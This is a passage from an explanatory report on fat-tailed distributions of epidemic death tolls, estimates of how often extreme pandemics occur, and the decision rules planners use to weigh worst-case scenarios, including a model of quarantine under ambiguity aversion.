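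Deleting entries at random cannot correct this. If a list contains nearly all the giant epidemics but few of the small ones, almost any random selection from it will also overrepresent the giant ones. Corral instead repeated the analysis for 1485 to 2000, when the record is more even, which left 50 epidemics and excluded the Black Death. The results barely changed. This gives some support to Cirillo and Taleb, since their findings do not depend on the Black Death, although Corral thinks the restricted list may be just as incomplete.

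Corral also objects to two of Cirillo and Taleb's plots. One shows the mean excess, the average amount by which tolls above a threshold exceed it. Under a power law with a finite mean, this rises in a straight line as the threshold rises, and they read their roughly straight line as a sign of a fat tail. But if the mean is infinite, as they believe, the mean excess is infinite too, so the finite values computed from data do not estimate anything.

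The other is a plot of the Hill estimator, a formula that calculates ξ directly from the largest observations. It can only return positive values, so a positive result is not evidence of a fat tail. The generalized Pareto fit can also return zero or a negative value, so a positive result from it is some evidence of a fat tail. It is not conclusive, because a very wide distribution without a fat tail can look like a power law over the range that 25 epidemics cover.

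### The log-normal alternative

Corral proposes a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve. The fitted curve starts at 1,000 deaths and has a mean of 10.43 and a standard deviation of 3.60 on the logarithmic scale, so an epidemic one standard deviation above the centre is about 37 times as deadly as one at the centre. The log-normal fits all 72 epidemics, whereas a power law fits acceptably only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths.

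Corral then generated artificial lists of 72 epidemics from the log-normal and applied Cirillo and Taleb's tests to them. The maximum-to-sum ratio of the artificial lists fell slowly without reaching zero, and their mean excess rose with the threshold, as in the real data. Neither plot can therefore rule out the log-normal, which has a finite mean and no fat tail.

A power law has the same exponent at every scale, while a log-normal looks like a power law whose exponent rises slowly as tolls grow. In the real data, the fitted exponent was 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths, 0.45 above 360,000, and more than 1 at the highest thresholds. A log-normal would produce this rise, although only a handful of epidemics remain at the highest thresholds.

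Corral also formally tested the two curves against each other. The log-normal did not fit the 21 deadliest epidemics significantly better than the simpler power law, but it did once smaller epidemics were included. This does not show that the tail follows a power law, because the artificial log-normal lists gave the same result. In those lists, the power law sufficed for the top 23 epidemics on average, and for between 3 and 68 in individual lists.

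None of this shows that the tolls are log-normal. Corral suspects that other curves would fit the data as well, and gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. If governments and the public react to a growing epidemic, they tend to push the reproduction number down to around 1. In simple models of random transmission, outbreak sizes at exactly 1 follow a power law with an exponent of 0.5. Corral acknowledges that this reasoning is highly idealised, and the data neither confirm nor contradict it.

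### Does the choice of curve matter for planning?

The two curves give nearly the same probabilities for every toll that planners have experienced. The table shows what share of epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths reach a given toll, calculated from each curve's published parameters.

| Deaths | On the list of 72 | Power law (Cirillo and Taleb) | Log-normal (Corral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 25% | 22% | 21% |
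| 10 million | 8.3% | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 100 million | 1.4% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | None | 0.38% | 0.25% |
| 5 billion | None | 0.11% | 0.06% |

The curves are almost indistinguishable up to 100 million deaths and differ only by a factor of two even at 5 billion, because the log-normal is so wide. Its local exponent, the rate at which probabilities fall around a given toll, rises from 0.3 at 200,000 deaths to 0.7 at 100 million and reaches 1 only at about 5.6 billion. The log-normal therefore falls as slowly as a power law with an infinite mean over almost the whole range of physically possible tolls.

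The means can be compared in the same way. An untruncated log-normal has a mean of exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm of the death toll. With Corral's values this is exp(10.43 + 6.48), or 22.1 million. But the curve starts at 1,000 deaths, and only 83.6 per cent of the untruncated distribution lies above that point. The part below adds almost nothing to the mean, so the mean of the rest is 22.1 million divided by 0.836, or 26.4 million.

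The curve still gives a probability of 0.037 per cent to epidemics that kill more than 7.7 billion people, which is impossible. If each of these is counted as 7.7 billion deaths, they add 2.8 million to the mean, and smaller epidemics add 11.4 million. The capped mean is therefore about 14 million deaths per epidemic, twice the 7 million that Cirillo and Taleb published and somewhat below the 20 million that their parameters imply. All three means are of the same order, so the expected toll remains large even with a curve that has no fat tail.

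But none of these means is reliable, because each depends mostly on events that have never happened. Under the log-normal, epidemics deadlier than the Black Death contribute more than four fifths of the 14 million. Under the power law, they contribute over three quarters of the mean toll above the 200,000 threshold.

Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, showed how much the mean death toll depends on the way a modeller imposes the upper limit. Corral took a power law with Cirillo and Taleb's exponent, starting at 200,000 deaths, and used several methods to limit it to a world population of 8 billion. Cutting the curve off abruptly gave a mean of 18 million deaths, while Cirillo and Taleb's transformation gave 26.5 million. A curve that fades out exponentially on a scale of 80 million deaths gave 2.7 million. The highest mean, 30 million, came from counting every toll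 above the limit as the death of the whole world population.

Cirillo and Taleb's transformation takes the probability that the power law gives to tolls above the world population and moves it to just below that limit, which explains the high mean. This makes an epidemic that kills nearly everyone more likely than one that kills somewhat fewer people, and Corral sees no physical reason for that.

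Data cannot show which limit is right, because the versions with a limit at the world population differ noticeably only above about a billion deaths. By the curves in the table, a list of 72 epidemics has only about a one in five chance of containing even one that large, and a single such event would not show which version was right. Corral concludes that calculating a mean is pointless and that risk assessments should use other measures. The 14 million figure above has the same problem. The probabilities of reaching 10 or 100 million deaths are more reliable, since both curves give similar values and the list contains at least one epidemic of each size.

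The two sides disagree less about the size of the danger than their dispute over fat tails suggests. Corral notes that the risk from a log-normal can be enormous and calculates, as a mathematical exercise, the expected final toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. The fitted log-normal gives 109 million, and a power law with an exponent below 1 gives an infinite expected toll. The 18 epidemics on the list that reached a million deaths killed 21 million on average. The shape of the distribution does not determine how a government should respond to these probabilities.

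### A larger record

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a larger and more recent record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, when public records had become more common. They knew the death toll for 182 of these, knew only that another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people, and had only dates for the remaining 105. They stopped at 1945 and left out epidemics that vaccines or effective treatments had ended, so that the data would describe how diseases behave when medicine cannot stop them.

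They studied intensity, meaning deaths per year divided by the world population at the time, instead of total deaths. The 1918 influenza, at 32 million deaths, had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. Intensity isn't capped at the world population as a death toll is, so they did not need a transformation like Cirillo and Taleb's. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 151 epidemics above their threshold, six times as many as Cirillo and Taleb had above theirs, and obtained a tail exponent of 0.71. The power law still fitted after they changed every intensity at random by up to 50 per cent.

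This is stronger evidence than the 72 epidemics provide, but a fat tail in intensity does not prove that total tolls have one, because a slow epidemic can kill many people at a low intensity. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, HIV killed about 30 million people over a century, yet its intensity was lower than that of the Asian flu, which killed 2 million in 1957 and 1958. Marani and colleagues point out that nobody has worked out how the distributions of intensity and total deaths are related.

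Their main text also does not compare the power law with a log-normal. The online essay *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* used their data to extrapolate the tail to the death of all humanity. It estimated an annual probability of 0.08 per cent with one threshold and effectively zero with another, which used only the two worst years. A reader who had analysed the same data commented that a power law with a cut-off fitted better, because the record contains fewer very severe pandemics than a pure power law predicts. This analysis is informal, but it agrees with Corral's point that the data do not extend to the far end of the tail.

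### How often extreme epidemics occur

Marani and colleagues estimate how many epidemics start each year, which Cirillo and Taleb do not. The yearly number varies ninefold in their data, so they let it change over time but assume that the distribution of intensity stays the same. If P is the probability that one epidemic stays below a given intensity, the probability that all n epidemics in a year do so is P to the power n. They average this probability over successive 20-year periods.

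Marani and colleagues found an error in their calculations, so the figures in the original article are out of date. *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023) gives intervals between events that are more than twice as long as most of the original ones. The data record, *A Global Epidemics Dataset (1500-2020)* (2021), now includes revised code.

| Event | Original interval | Corrected interval (95% range) |
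|---|---|---|
| 1918-scale pandemic, at the rate of epidemics around 1918 | 91 years | 181 years (151–223) |
| 1918-scale pandemic, at the 2000–2019 rate | 400 years | 877 years (730–1,081) |
| Covid-19 at its recorded intensity | 59 years | 129 years (120–140) |
| Covid-19 without control measures | 209 years | 523 years (450–622) |

The shorter Covid-19 interval uses recorded deaths, about 2.5 million a year by mid-2021. The longer one differs only in multiplying these by eight, a factor from modelling how many people would have died in Italy without restrictions. The longer interval better indicates how often a pathogen as dangerous as the Covid-19 virus appears, because most of the historical epidemics in the data ran their course without effective control. But a factor from one country's first wave may not hold for the world, and recorded deaths understate the true toll, so the estimated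 intensity could be too high or too low.

Marani and colleagues use the 523-year interval to calculate a 17 per cent chance that a person who lives for 100 years will experience such a pandemic. The original article gave 38 per cent, which remains uncorrected in its summary box. The published ranges understate the uncertainty because they account for random errors in the historical intensities but not for the possibility that the curve is wrong or that conditions have changed.

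### Do past frequencies still apply?

All these estimates assume that epidemics from past centuries are a fair guide to the present. One difficulty is that the world's population has grown. Cirillo and Taleb also analysed tolls scaled up to today's population and got similar results. The Antonine Plague of the second century killed about 7.5 million people, or 3.7 per cent of humanity, which would be equivalent to 283 million deaths today. The Black Death would be equivalent to 2.7 billion.

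This scaling treats every epidemic as if it had struck the whole world. The Plague of Athens killed about 88,000 people, but its scaled toll is 13.4 million because the world then had only about 50 million inhabitants. Corral asks why the scaling should not use the population of Greece instead. Unscaled tolls, however, ignore population growth, and an epidemic today could reach far more people than existed in 429 BC.

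Some past catastrophes also depended on conditions that no longer exist. In the data behind *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, the worst year is 1520, when epidemics killed an estimated 10 per cent of the world's people. Most of them died in the Americas, where European colonisers had introduced diseases to which people there had no immunity. No comparably large population is isolated from the rest of the world today, so a natural epidemic of this kind is much less likely.

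Medicine has changed as well. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticises an estimate by Bernstein and colleagues that epidemics since 1918 have killed 3.3 million people a year on average, adjusted for population. The estimate includes the 1918 influenza, which struck before antibiotics existed and raises the average almost tenfold. The objection about antibiotics is fair, but an event should not be left out just because it dominates the average. When tolls are this unequal, a single event will dominate nearly any long record, and leaving it out would bias the average downwards. The important question is how many people a virus like that of 1918 would kill today, and we cannot answer it from a list of historical tolls.

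Other changes increase the danger. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, describe how one guest at a Hong Kong hotel in 2003 infected ten others with SARS. Six of them flew to five countries, and outbreaks began in Hanoi, Singapore and Toronto within days. Madhav and colleagues also expect deforestation and climate change to bring people into contact with more animals that carry unfamiliar viruses.

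The rate at which viruses pass from animals to people seems to be rising. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Emerging Viral Zoonotic Diseases, 2016–2026* reports an analysis by Meadows and colleagues of outbreaks of selected dangerous viruses between 1940 and 2021. The number of events grew by about 5 per cent a year, doubling every 14 years, and deaths grew by 8.7 per cent a year even without Covid-19. The review suggests that better detection of small outbreaks explains the difference between the two rates. But better detection would inflate the number of events more than the number of deaths, so events would appear to grow faster than deaths, not slower. It may still account for part of the growth in events.

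Over a longer period the trend is the opposite. In Marani and colleagues' data, fewer epidemics started per year in 2000–2019 than around 1918, so the average time between 1918-scale pandemics rose from 181 years to 877. The same essay on extinction finds that annual epidemic deaths, as a share of the world population, fell by about 1 per cent a year between 1500 and 2023. That trend rests partly on a guess that only about a tenth of deaths were recorded in 1700.

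Both trends can hold if old diseases such as smallpox, plague and typhus declined faster than new ones emerged, but then the historical average reflects a mix of diseases that no longer exists. Marani and colleagues calculate that if the rate of emergence tripled, which they think is possible given recent trends, the interval between 1918-scale pandemics would shrink from 877 to 292 years. No plausible change in the shape of the curve below 100 million deaths has an effect that large.

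Madhav and colleagues simulated future epidemics instead of fitting a curve to past ones. Their model accounts for the spread of viruses from animals to humans, global travel and governments' capacity to respond. *Global health 2050* describes the result as tens of thousands of possible respiratory pandemics. On average, the simulated pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year, and viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola kill another 26,000. A pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of occurring each year, which means about once every 33 to 50 years. That is about three times as often as Marani and colleagues estimate for a pandemic of Covid-19's recorded intensity.

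A rough calculation from the historical list gives a similar number of annual deaths, but with a wide margin. The list contains about one epidemic every ten years between 1485 and 2000, so a mean of 14 million deaths per epidemic implies 1.4 million deaths a year. Since 2000 it contains about one every two years, which would imply 7 million. That figure is probably too high, because most of the recent entries are small epidemics of a kind that earlier chroniclers missed. Even so, the uncertainty about how often epidemics occur is at least as large as the difference between the power law and the log-normal, and it matters just as much to a government deciding how much to spend before an outbreak.

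Madhav and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound because the simulations leave out laboratory accidents, deliberate releases, insect-borne diseases and pathogens that scientists do not yet suspect can infect people. They point out that HIV would have belonged to that last group not long ago.

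## How does averaging over scenarios differ from planning for the tail?

A government can know roughly how often extreme epidemics occur and still not know how much weight to give that risk when a new virus appears. Some planners prepare only for the most likely scenario. Others average a policy's outcomes over all scenarios, weighting each by its probability. Others judge a policy by its worst outcomes. Cirillo and Taleb's criticism of policies based on point estimates applies fully to the first approach but less to the second, because an average can include the extreme scenarios.

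### Two policies and three scenarios

Suppose planners must choose between light measures, such as hygiene advice and isolation of the sick, and strong ones, such as closing schools and workplaces. The table gives an invented loss for each policy in three scenarios, combining deaths, illness and economic damage in arbitrary units.

| Scenario | Probability | Loss with light measures | Loss with strong measures |
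|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 72% | 5 | 60 |
| Serious | 25% | 100 | 80 |
| Extreme | 3% | 1,000 | 300 |

A planner who looks only at the most likely scenario, the mild one, compares 5 with 60 and chooses light measures, and would do so even if the extreme scenario killed everyone. Relying on a single forecast carries a similar risk. *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking* describes how, in April 2020, the University of Washington's Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation forecast about 60,000 American deaths in the first wave of Covid-19. The toll passed that figure before the end of April and reached 125,000 by 1 July. The model had reportedly influenced White House discussions of strategy.

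Averaging uses all three rows. The expected loss is 0.72 × 5 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 58.6 for light measures and 72.2 for strong ones, so averaging also favours light measures, but by a much smaller margin. The extreme scenario contributes 30 of the 58.6 despite its probability of 3 per cent. Averaging therefore accounts for the tail, as long as the extreme scenario is on the list with its full loss. If planners drop it and add its 3 per cent to the mild scenario, the averages fall to about 29 and 65, and light measures look far safer than they are.

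The result depends on the probability of the extreme scenario, which nobody knows well. If the serious scenario stays at 25 per cent, each percentage point moved from the mild scenario to the extreme one adds about 10 to the average loss under light measures and 2.4 under strong ones. Strong measures have the lower average loss once the probability of the extreme scenario passes about 4.8 per cent. An error in the size of the loss can also change the result. At a probability of 3 per cent, averaging favours strong measures if light ones would lose more than about 1,450 in the extreme scenario.

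### Averaging the inputs instead of the outcomes

Running a model once with average parameter values gives a different answer from averaging the results over scenarios. Suppose the share of infected people who need hospital care is 1 per cent in the mild scenario, 3 per cent in the serious one and 10 per cent in the extreme one. The average share is 1.77 per cent. If losses rise in a straight line between one scenario and the next, a single run at 1.77 per cent gives a loss of about 42 for light measures and 68 for strong ones.

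Both figures are too low, and the figure for light measures is further off, because losses rise faster as hospitals fill up. The same effect, called Jensen's inequality, made the estimate of early infections from a single run too low when the growth rate was uncertain.

Running the model once at the average parameter value, instead of averaging losses over the scenarios, can reverse a decision. If the extreme scenario has a probability of 6 per cent and the mild one 69 per cent, the average losses are 88 for light measures and 79 for strong ones, which favours strong measures. The single run gives losses of 54 and 70, which favours light measures. A planner who relied on the single run might believe it had accounted for the extreme scenario.

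### Rules for judging the worst outcomes

Decision theorists have proposed several rules that give bad outcomes more weight. The table applies them to the example, and in each row the planner prefers the policy with the lower figure.

| Rule | Light measures | Strong measures | What the planner must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 58.6 | 72.2 | Losses and probabilities for every scenario |
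| Expected shortfall, worst 10% | 370 | 146 | Losses and probabilities for the bad scenarios |
| Maximin | 1,000 | 300 | A complete list of scenarios and their losses |
| Minimax regret | 700 | 55 | The same, and the best policy in each scenario |
| Ambiguity aversion | 113 | 74 | Probabilities, and a degree of distrust in them |

Expected shortfall is the average loss over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. Here the worst 10 per cent consists of the extreme scenario, which has a probability of 3 per cent, and 7 percentage points of the serious one. The expected shortfall for light measures is therefore (3 × 1,000 + 7 × 100)/10 = 370. The choice of 10 per cent is arbitrary, but strong measures have the lower expected shortfall here for any share below about 75 per cent.

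The weakness of expected shortfall is that it gives little weight to the losses strong measures cause when the epidemic turns out mild. If strong measures lost 80 in the mild scenario instead of 60, their expected shortfall would still be 146, although their average loss would rise from 72.2 to 86.6. Planners also still need to estimate the probability of the extreme scenario. Raising that probability by one percentage point increases the expected shortfall of light measures by 90, nine times as much as it increases their average loss.

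Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald proposed in 1950, ignores probabilities and selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Its choice therefore depends entirely on which scenarios are listed. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which strong measures fail to stop the virus and also disrupt food supplies, so that the loss is 1,100 under strong measures and 1,000 under light ones. Maximin now selects light measures, even if the new scenario has a probability of one in a million.

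Minimax regret, which goes back to Leonard Savage, compares each policy with the best one available in the same scenario. In the mild scenario, strong measures lose 55 more than light ones, so their regret is 55. Light measures have a regret of 20 in the serious scenario and 700 in the extreme one. Strong measures have the smaller maximum regret, and adding the food-supply scenario raises it only to 100. But minimax regret also depends on which scenarios are listed. Without the extreme scenario, the maximum regret is 20 for light measures and 55 for strong ones, so minimax regret favours light measures, while maximin still favours strong ones.

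Regret is easy to calculate in a small table but much harder when there are many possibilities and planners must also learn from data. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that exact minimax regret rules exist for very few problems, so policymakers often cannot use them. It offers a numerical method for approximating these rules.

### Rules for doubtful probabilities

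Planners often have some idea of the probabilities but do not trust it. Ambiguity-averse planners respond by giving extra weight to unfavourable models. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent divide uncertainty beyond ordinary risk into ambiguity, where the right weights for competing models are unknown, and misspecification, where the models themselves are flawed. In one version of their method, the planner starts with a best guess at the probabilities and looks for the shift that would make a policy perform worst, with a penalty for moving far from the guess.

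The solution is to multiply each probability by exp(loss/ξ), where ξ sets the size of the penalty, and rescale the results to add up to 1. If ξ is 500, the probability of the extreme scenario rises from 3 to 18 per cent when the planner evaluates light measures, but only to 5 per cent for strong measures, because the losses in that scenario are smaller. Including the penalty, the value of a policy is ξ ln(Σ p exp(loss/ξ)), which gives the 113 and 74 in the table.

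A very large ξ gives the ordinary average, and a very small one gives maximin. At a ξ of 2,000, the figures are 67 and 73, and light measures are again the better choice. Data can't determine the right ξ, because ξ expresses how much the planner dislikes not knowing the probabilities.

Planners can instead work with a range of probabilities. Under the multiple-priors rule, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, a planner calculates each policy's average loss for every set of probabilities that seems credible and judges the policy by its worst average. If the extreme scenario could have any probability from 1 to 10 per cent, and the serious one stays at 25 per cent, the worst averages are 128 for light measures and 89 for strong ones. The choice depends on the top of the range, and the rule would favour light measures if that were 4 per cent.

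Danielson, Ekenberg and colleagues (2023), in *A risk-based decision framework for policy analysis of societal pandemic effects*, also let experts give intervals instead of exact numbers, but still base the decision on expected value. They applied their framework in Botswana, Romania and Jordan, and later to planning in Sweden during the third wave of Covid-19. In the example, if experts put the probability of the extreme scenario at 1 to 6 per cent, the average is 39 to 88 for light measures and 67 to 79 for strong ones. These ranges overlap, and the decision depends on whether the probability is above or below 4.8 per cent.

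Robust decision making is a search for policies that do acceptably in most scenarios, instead of the best policy under one set of assumptions. Suppose planners call a policy acceptable if its loss is within 60 of the lowest available in that scenario. Strong measures then pass in all three scenarios, while light measures fail in the extreme one. If the margin is 50, each policy passes in only two, so the planners would look for a third policy, perhaps light measures with a prepared plan for rapid closures. This search is often the most useful part of the method, since the other rules don't produce new options. The method has two weaknesses: planners must choose the margin themselves, and counting scenarios equally can give a far-fetched one as much influence as a likely one.

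### When the average does not converge

The list of scenarios has so far ended at a loss of 1,000. Under Cirillo and Taleb's power law, an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. If the list for light measures continued in this way, it would include a loss of 10,000 at a probability of 0.75 per cent and a loss of 100,000 at 0.19 per cent. The extreme scenario, with its loss of 1,000, contributes 30 to the average, and the two new ones would add 75 and 188. The average keeps growing as scenarios are added, so it depends on where the planner ends the list.

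Expected shortfall has the same problem, because it is also an average and includes the same scenarios. Maximin also fails, because there is no worst outcome. A planner can still calculate the loss that only one epidemic in a hundred would exceed, but this figure does not measure how large the losses beyond that point are.

The economist Martin Weitzman showed that an average can fail to converge even when the underlying events have a thin tail. In a result known as the dismal theorem, Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considered a society that does not know how variable its future is. Let C be future consumption, with today's consumption equal to 1, and let y be its logarithm. One more unit of consumption is worth C^−η, where η measures aversion to risk, so it is worth more the poorer people are. Its expected value is

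E[C^−η] = ∫ exp(−ηy) f(y) dy

where f(y) is the probability density of y. If y is normally distributed with a known standard deviation, the integral is finite. If people must estimate the standard deviation from a finite number of observations, and start with no strong prior knowledge of it, they have to allow for the chance that it is much larger than it seems. This turns the normal distribution into Student's t-distribution, whose tail is a power law. As y falls, exp(−ηy) grows exponentially while f(y) shrinks only as a power of y, so the integral is infinite. More data make the tail thinner but never thin enough.

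Weitzman then set a lower limit on consumption, a point at which society effectively dies, and tied it to the amount people would pay to reduce the risk of reaching it. The answer is then finite but depends on the limit. With η at 2, valuing survival at 100 times annual consumption puts the limit at about 1 per cent of current consumption, and valuing it at 1,000 times puts it at 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows the right value for the survival of a whole civilisation. A limit on deaths creates the same difficulty for epidemics, as Corral's means of 2.7 to 30 million showed.

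William Nordhaus, another climate economist, wrote the main reply. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem's conditions are limited. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) develops the argument with the example of a building code for an earthquake zone. Planners first consider only earthquakes likely enough to occur once a century and ban building within 100 metres of the fault. They then include rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the best distance soon stops changing, the far tail is irrelevant. If it settles slowly, the tail matters but planners can still find an answer. The analysis breaks down as the dismal theorem implies only if the distance keeps rising, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres.

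Nordhaus argues that a fat tail causes this breakdown only if the harm from losing everything is infinite. He argues that this assumption leads to absurd decisions, since a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision.

Nordhaus also looked for a sufficiently fat tail in the economic record of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The tail exponent was about 4.2 for large falls in output and 2.4 for falls of more than 70 per cent. At an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, but Weitzman considers an η of 2 plausible. This evidence is weaker for pandemics because it comes from disasters in single countries, which could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid. The period also contains no pandemic on the scale of 1918.

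The more useful objection for pandemic planning is that the dismal theorem does not include policies. It concerns the size of the expected loss, but a planner needs to know how much each measure would reduce that loss. Suppose the example had another scenario, with a probability of 1 per cent, in which both policies lose 10,000. Both averages would rise by about 100, and their order would not change. An infinite expected loss gives no reason to prefer strong measures unless they reduce losses in the far tail. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas about catastrophic uncertainty than to the particular mathematics, and those ideas survive much of this criticism. Where planners cut off the tail can still determine their decision, so they should at least check whether it changes when they move the cut-off.

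### The decision theorists' case in Covid-19

The economist Charles Manski argued that pandemic planners lacked credible probabilities for averaging over scenarios. In *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020), Manski criticises epidemiologists and economists for "incredible certitude", meaning exact predictions that rest on weak data and unsupported assumptions. Manski and Francesca Molinari calculated how much the available data could establish using only assumptions they could defend, such as that untested people were less likely to be infected than tested ones. They estimated that by 24 April 2020, between 0.4 and 52.5 per cent of people in Illinois and between 0.6 and 47.1 per cent of people in Italy had been infected, and that Italy's infection fatality rate was between 0.1 and 7.7 per cent. Studies with stronger assumptions produced much narrower estimates, but researchers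 disagreed about the assumptions.

Manski accepts averaging for planners who have a credible set of probabilities and prefers minimax regret for those who do not. Minimax regret also allows a mixed policy. For two options, *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) gives the share of the population that receives each option as the other option's maximum regret divided by the sum of the two maximum regrets. In the example, strong measures would cover 700/(700 + 55), or about 93 per cent of the country, and light ones the remaining 7 per cent. This limits the maximum regret to 51, compared with 55 for strong measures everywhere.

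Manski calls the full proposal adaptive diversification. Planners would assign different policies to different places at random, compare the results and shift more places to whichever policy worked better. American states already had different policies, but they had chosen them for their own reasons, so Manski suggested that the federal government use incentives to create a better mix. The 93 per cent figure assumes that each region's loss depends only on its own measures, but people carry infections across borders, so an outbreak in the lightly restricted 7 per cent could reach all the others.

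Berger, Berger and colleagues (2021), in *Rational policymaking during a pandemic*, make a broader case for decision theory. They argue that even informal use of its rules would make policy more responsible and transparent. Their working paper, *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (2020), applies four rules to the question of how many weeks to close schools, up to a maximum of 20. Three models give the net benefit of a closure lasting a weeks:

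- if children spread the virus as they spread influenza, 10 + 4a − 0.1a²
- if children hardly spread it, 90 − 0.1a²
- if closures help but less and less over time, 60 + 4a − 0.2a²

The best length is 20 weeks under the influenza-like model, zero if children hardly spread the virus, and 10 if the benefits decline. Averaging the three with equal weights gives 10 weeks. Moderate ambiguity aversion gives about 12. The multiple-priors rule gives about 13 if the planner also considers a set of weights that excludes the model in which children hardly spread the virus. Maximin gives 20.

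The maximin result is fragile, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge when they call the rule "vulnerable to outliers". It arises because the influenza-like model has the lowest net benefit at every length below 20 weeks. If the constant in the model where children hardly spread the virus were 10 instead of 90, that model would become the worst case at every length, and maximin would recommend no closure. The average and minimax regret would both still recommend 10 weeks. A cautious planner therefore cannot assume that maximin will favour the stricter measure.

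Lars Peter Hansen, one of the economists behind the school example, says in Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy* that no single rule is right. A governor might give one model a 50 per cent chance of being accurate, another 30 per cent and two others 10 per cent each, but would usually lack the information and expertise to justify those numbers. Hansen recommends starting with such weights and testing how much changing them alters the decision. Danielson and colleagues object that the approach does not specify how to choose the criteria or how to combine the preferences of different groups, such as parents, hospital staff and employers, who may value a school closure differently.

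*Hayek on complexity, uncertainty and pandemic response* goes further and argues that calculations of this kind may be impossible in a pandemic, because the necessary data either do not exist or reveal little about cause and effect. In that case, much of the response will be guesswork by central authorities. The losses in any real version of the table may well be guesses. But authorities still have to choose a response, and working through the rules can reduce many guesses to one or two that matter, such as whether the probability of the extreme scenario is above or below 1 in 20.

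All of these methods depend on someone having thought of the right scenarios, so Siegenfeld and colleagues' warning about uncertainties the modeller chose not to vary applies to the worst case as much as to the average. Thorén and Gerlee (2024) add in *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* that epidemic models affect which uncertainties planners see, and that these may not be the ones planners need to know about.

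## What does a compartmental model recommend to a planner who fears the worst case?

In March 2020 some public figures treated uncertainty as a reason to hold back. New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, was "very resistant to take actions that we're not certain would be helpful" if they cost people their livelihoods. Barnett, Buchak and Yannelis (2023), in *Epidemic responses under uncertainty*, tested this argument by combining an SIR model with a decision rule that gives extra weight to bad scenarios. A planner following this rule imposed quarantine earlier and kept it stricter and longer than one who averaged over the same scenarios. However, the advice depends on which worst cases the modeller includes.

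### A planner who leans towards bad models

The planner chooses q, the share of the American population in quarantine at each moment. Quarantine here includes school closures, business closures and stay-at-home orders. It multiplies transmission by (1 − ζq)², where ζ measures how well quarantine works. The term is squared because quarantine removes both susceptible and infectious people from circulation. Quarantined people produce nothing, and the disruption can also make everyone else less productive. The planner wants to maximize the long-run value of consumption and expects a vaccine and cure after about a year.

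Four things are unknown, and each can take two values.

| Unknown | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Infection fatality rate | 0.5% | 2% |
| Effectiveness of quarantine (ζ) | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Annual output lost if half the population is in quarantine for six weeks | 6.25% | About 9% |

Together they make 16 models. Barnett and colleagues call the second unknown the case fatality rate, but they define it as the share of infected people who die, which is the infection fatality rate (IFR). This rate rises as hospitals fill and doubles when 20 per cent of the population is infected at once.

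Depending on which model is true, the best policy ranges from no quarantine to quarantining 80 per cent of people, and lasts up to nearly a year. Even with the best policy for each model, deaths range from a fraction of 1 per cent of the population to almost 4 per cent. An ordinary sensitivity analysis ends with this list of policies, which is little help to a planner who doesn't know which model is true.

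Barnett and colleagues therefore give each model θ a prior weight π(θ), which in their main case is 1/16. A neutral planner keeps these weights and averages over them. An ambiguity-averse planner replaces them with new ones, π̃(θ), by Hansen and Sargent's method, with a penalty of ξ Σ π̃ log(π̃/π) for moving away from the old weights. The appendix, *Supplementary Information for Epidemic Responses Under Uncertainty*, gives the solution in its simplest form:

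π̃(θ) = π(θ) exp(−V(θ)/ξ) / Σ π(θ) exp(−V(θ)/ξ)

V(θ), the welfare the planner expects if model θ is true, replaces the loss in the three-scenario example, with the sign reversed. If one model's V is lower than another's by ξ, its weight is multiplied by 2.7 relative to the other's, and if it is lower by 2ξ, by 7.4. In the main results, the exponent contains each model's current effect on welfare instead of V(θ), so the weights shift from week to week as infections rise and fall.

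A small ξ makes the planner very fearful, so the choice of ξ needs justification. Barnett and colleagues simulated many year-long epidemics under the original weights and under the tilted ones, and calculated how often a statistician would attribute the data to the wrong set. An error rate of 50 per cent would mean the data cannot distinguish the two sets. With ξ at 0.0032, the rate never fell below 10 per cent, so a year of data would not clearly rule out the tilted weights. This check is an advantage over maximin, under which any scenario that someone adds to the list counts.

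### What the two planners do

In the comparison, the true disease has parameters in the middle of the grid, with an R0 of 3 and a ζ of 0.5. The paper gives the IFR as 1.09 per cent, although the average of the paper's two IFR values is 1.25 per cent.

| | Neutral planner | Ambiguity-averse planner |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine at the start | None | 25% of the population |
| Peak quarantine | About 50%, around week 8 | Just over 60%, around week 10 |
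| End of quarantine | About week 15 | Just before week 25 |
| Peak share infected | About 15% | Under 10% |
| Deaths | About 1.5% of the population | Lower by 0.25 to 0.5 percentage points |

In a country of 330 million people, 1.5 per cent is about 5 million deaths, and the stricter policy would prevent roughly 0.8 to 1.7 million of them.

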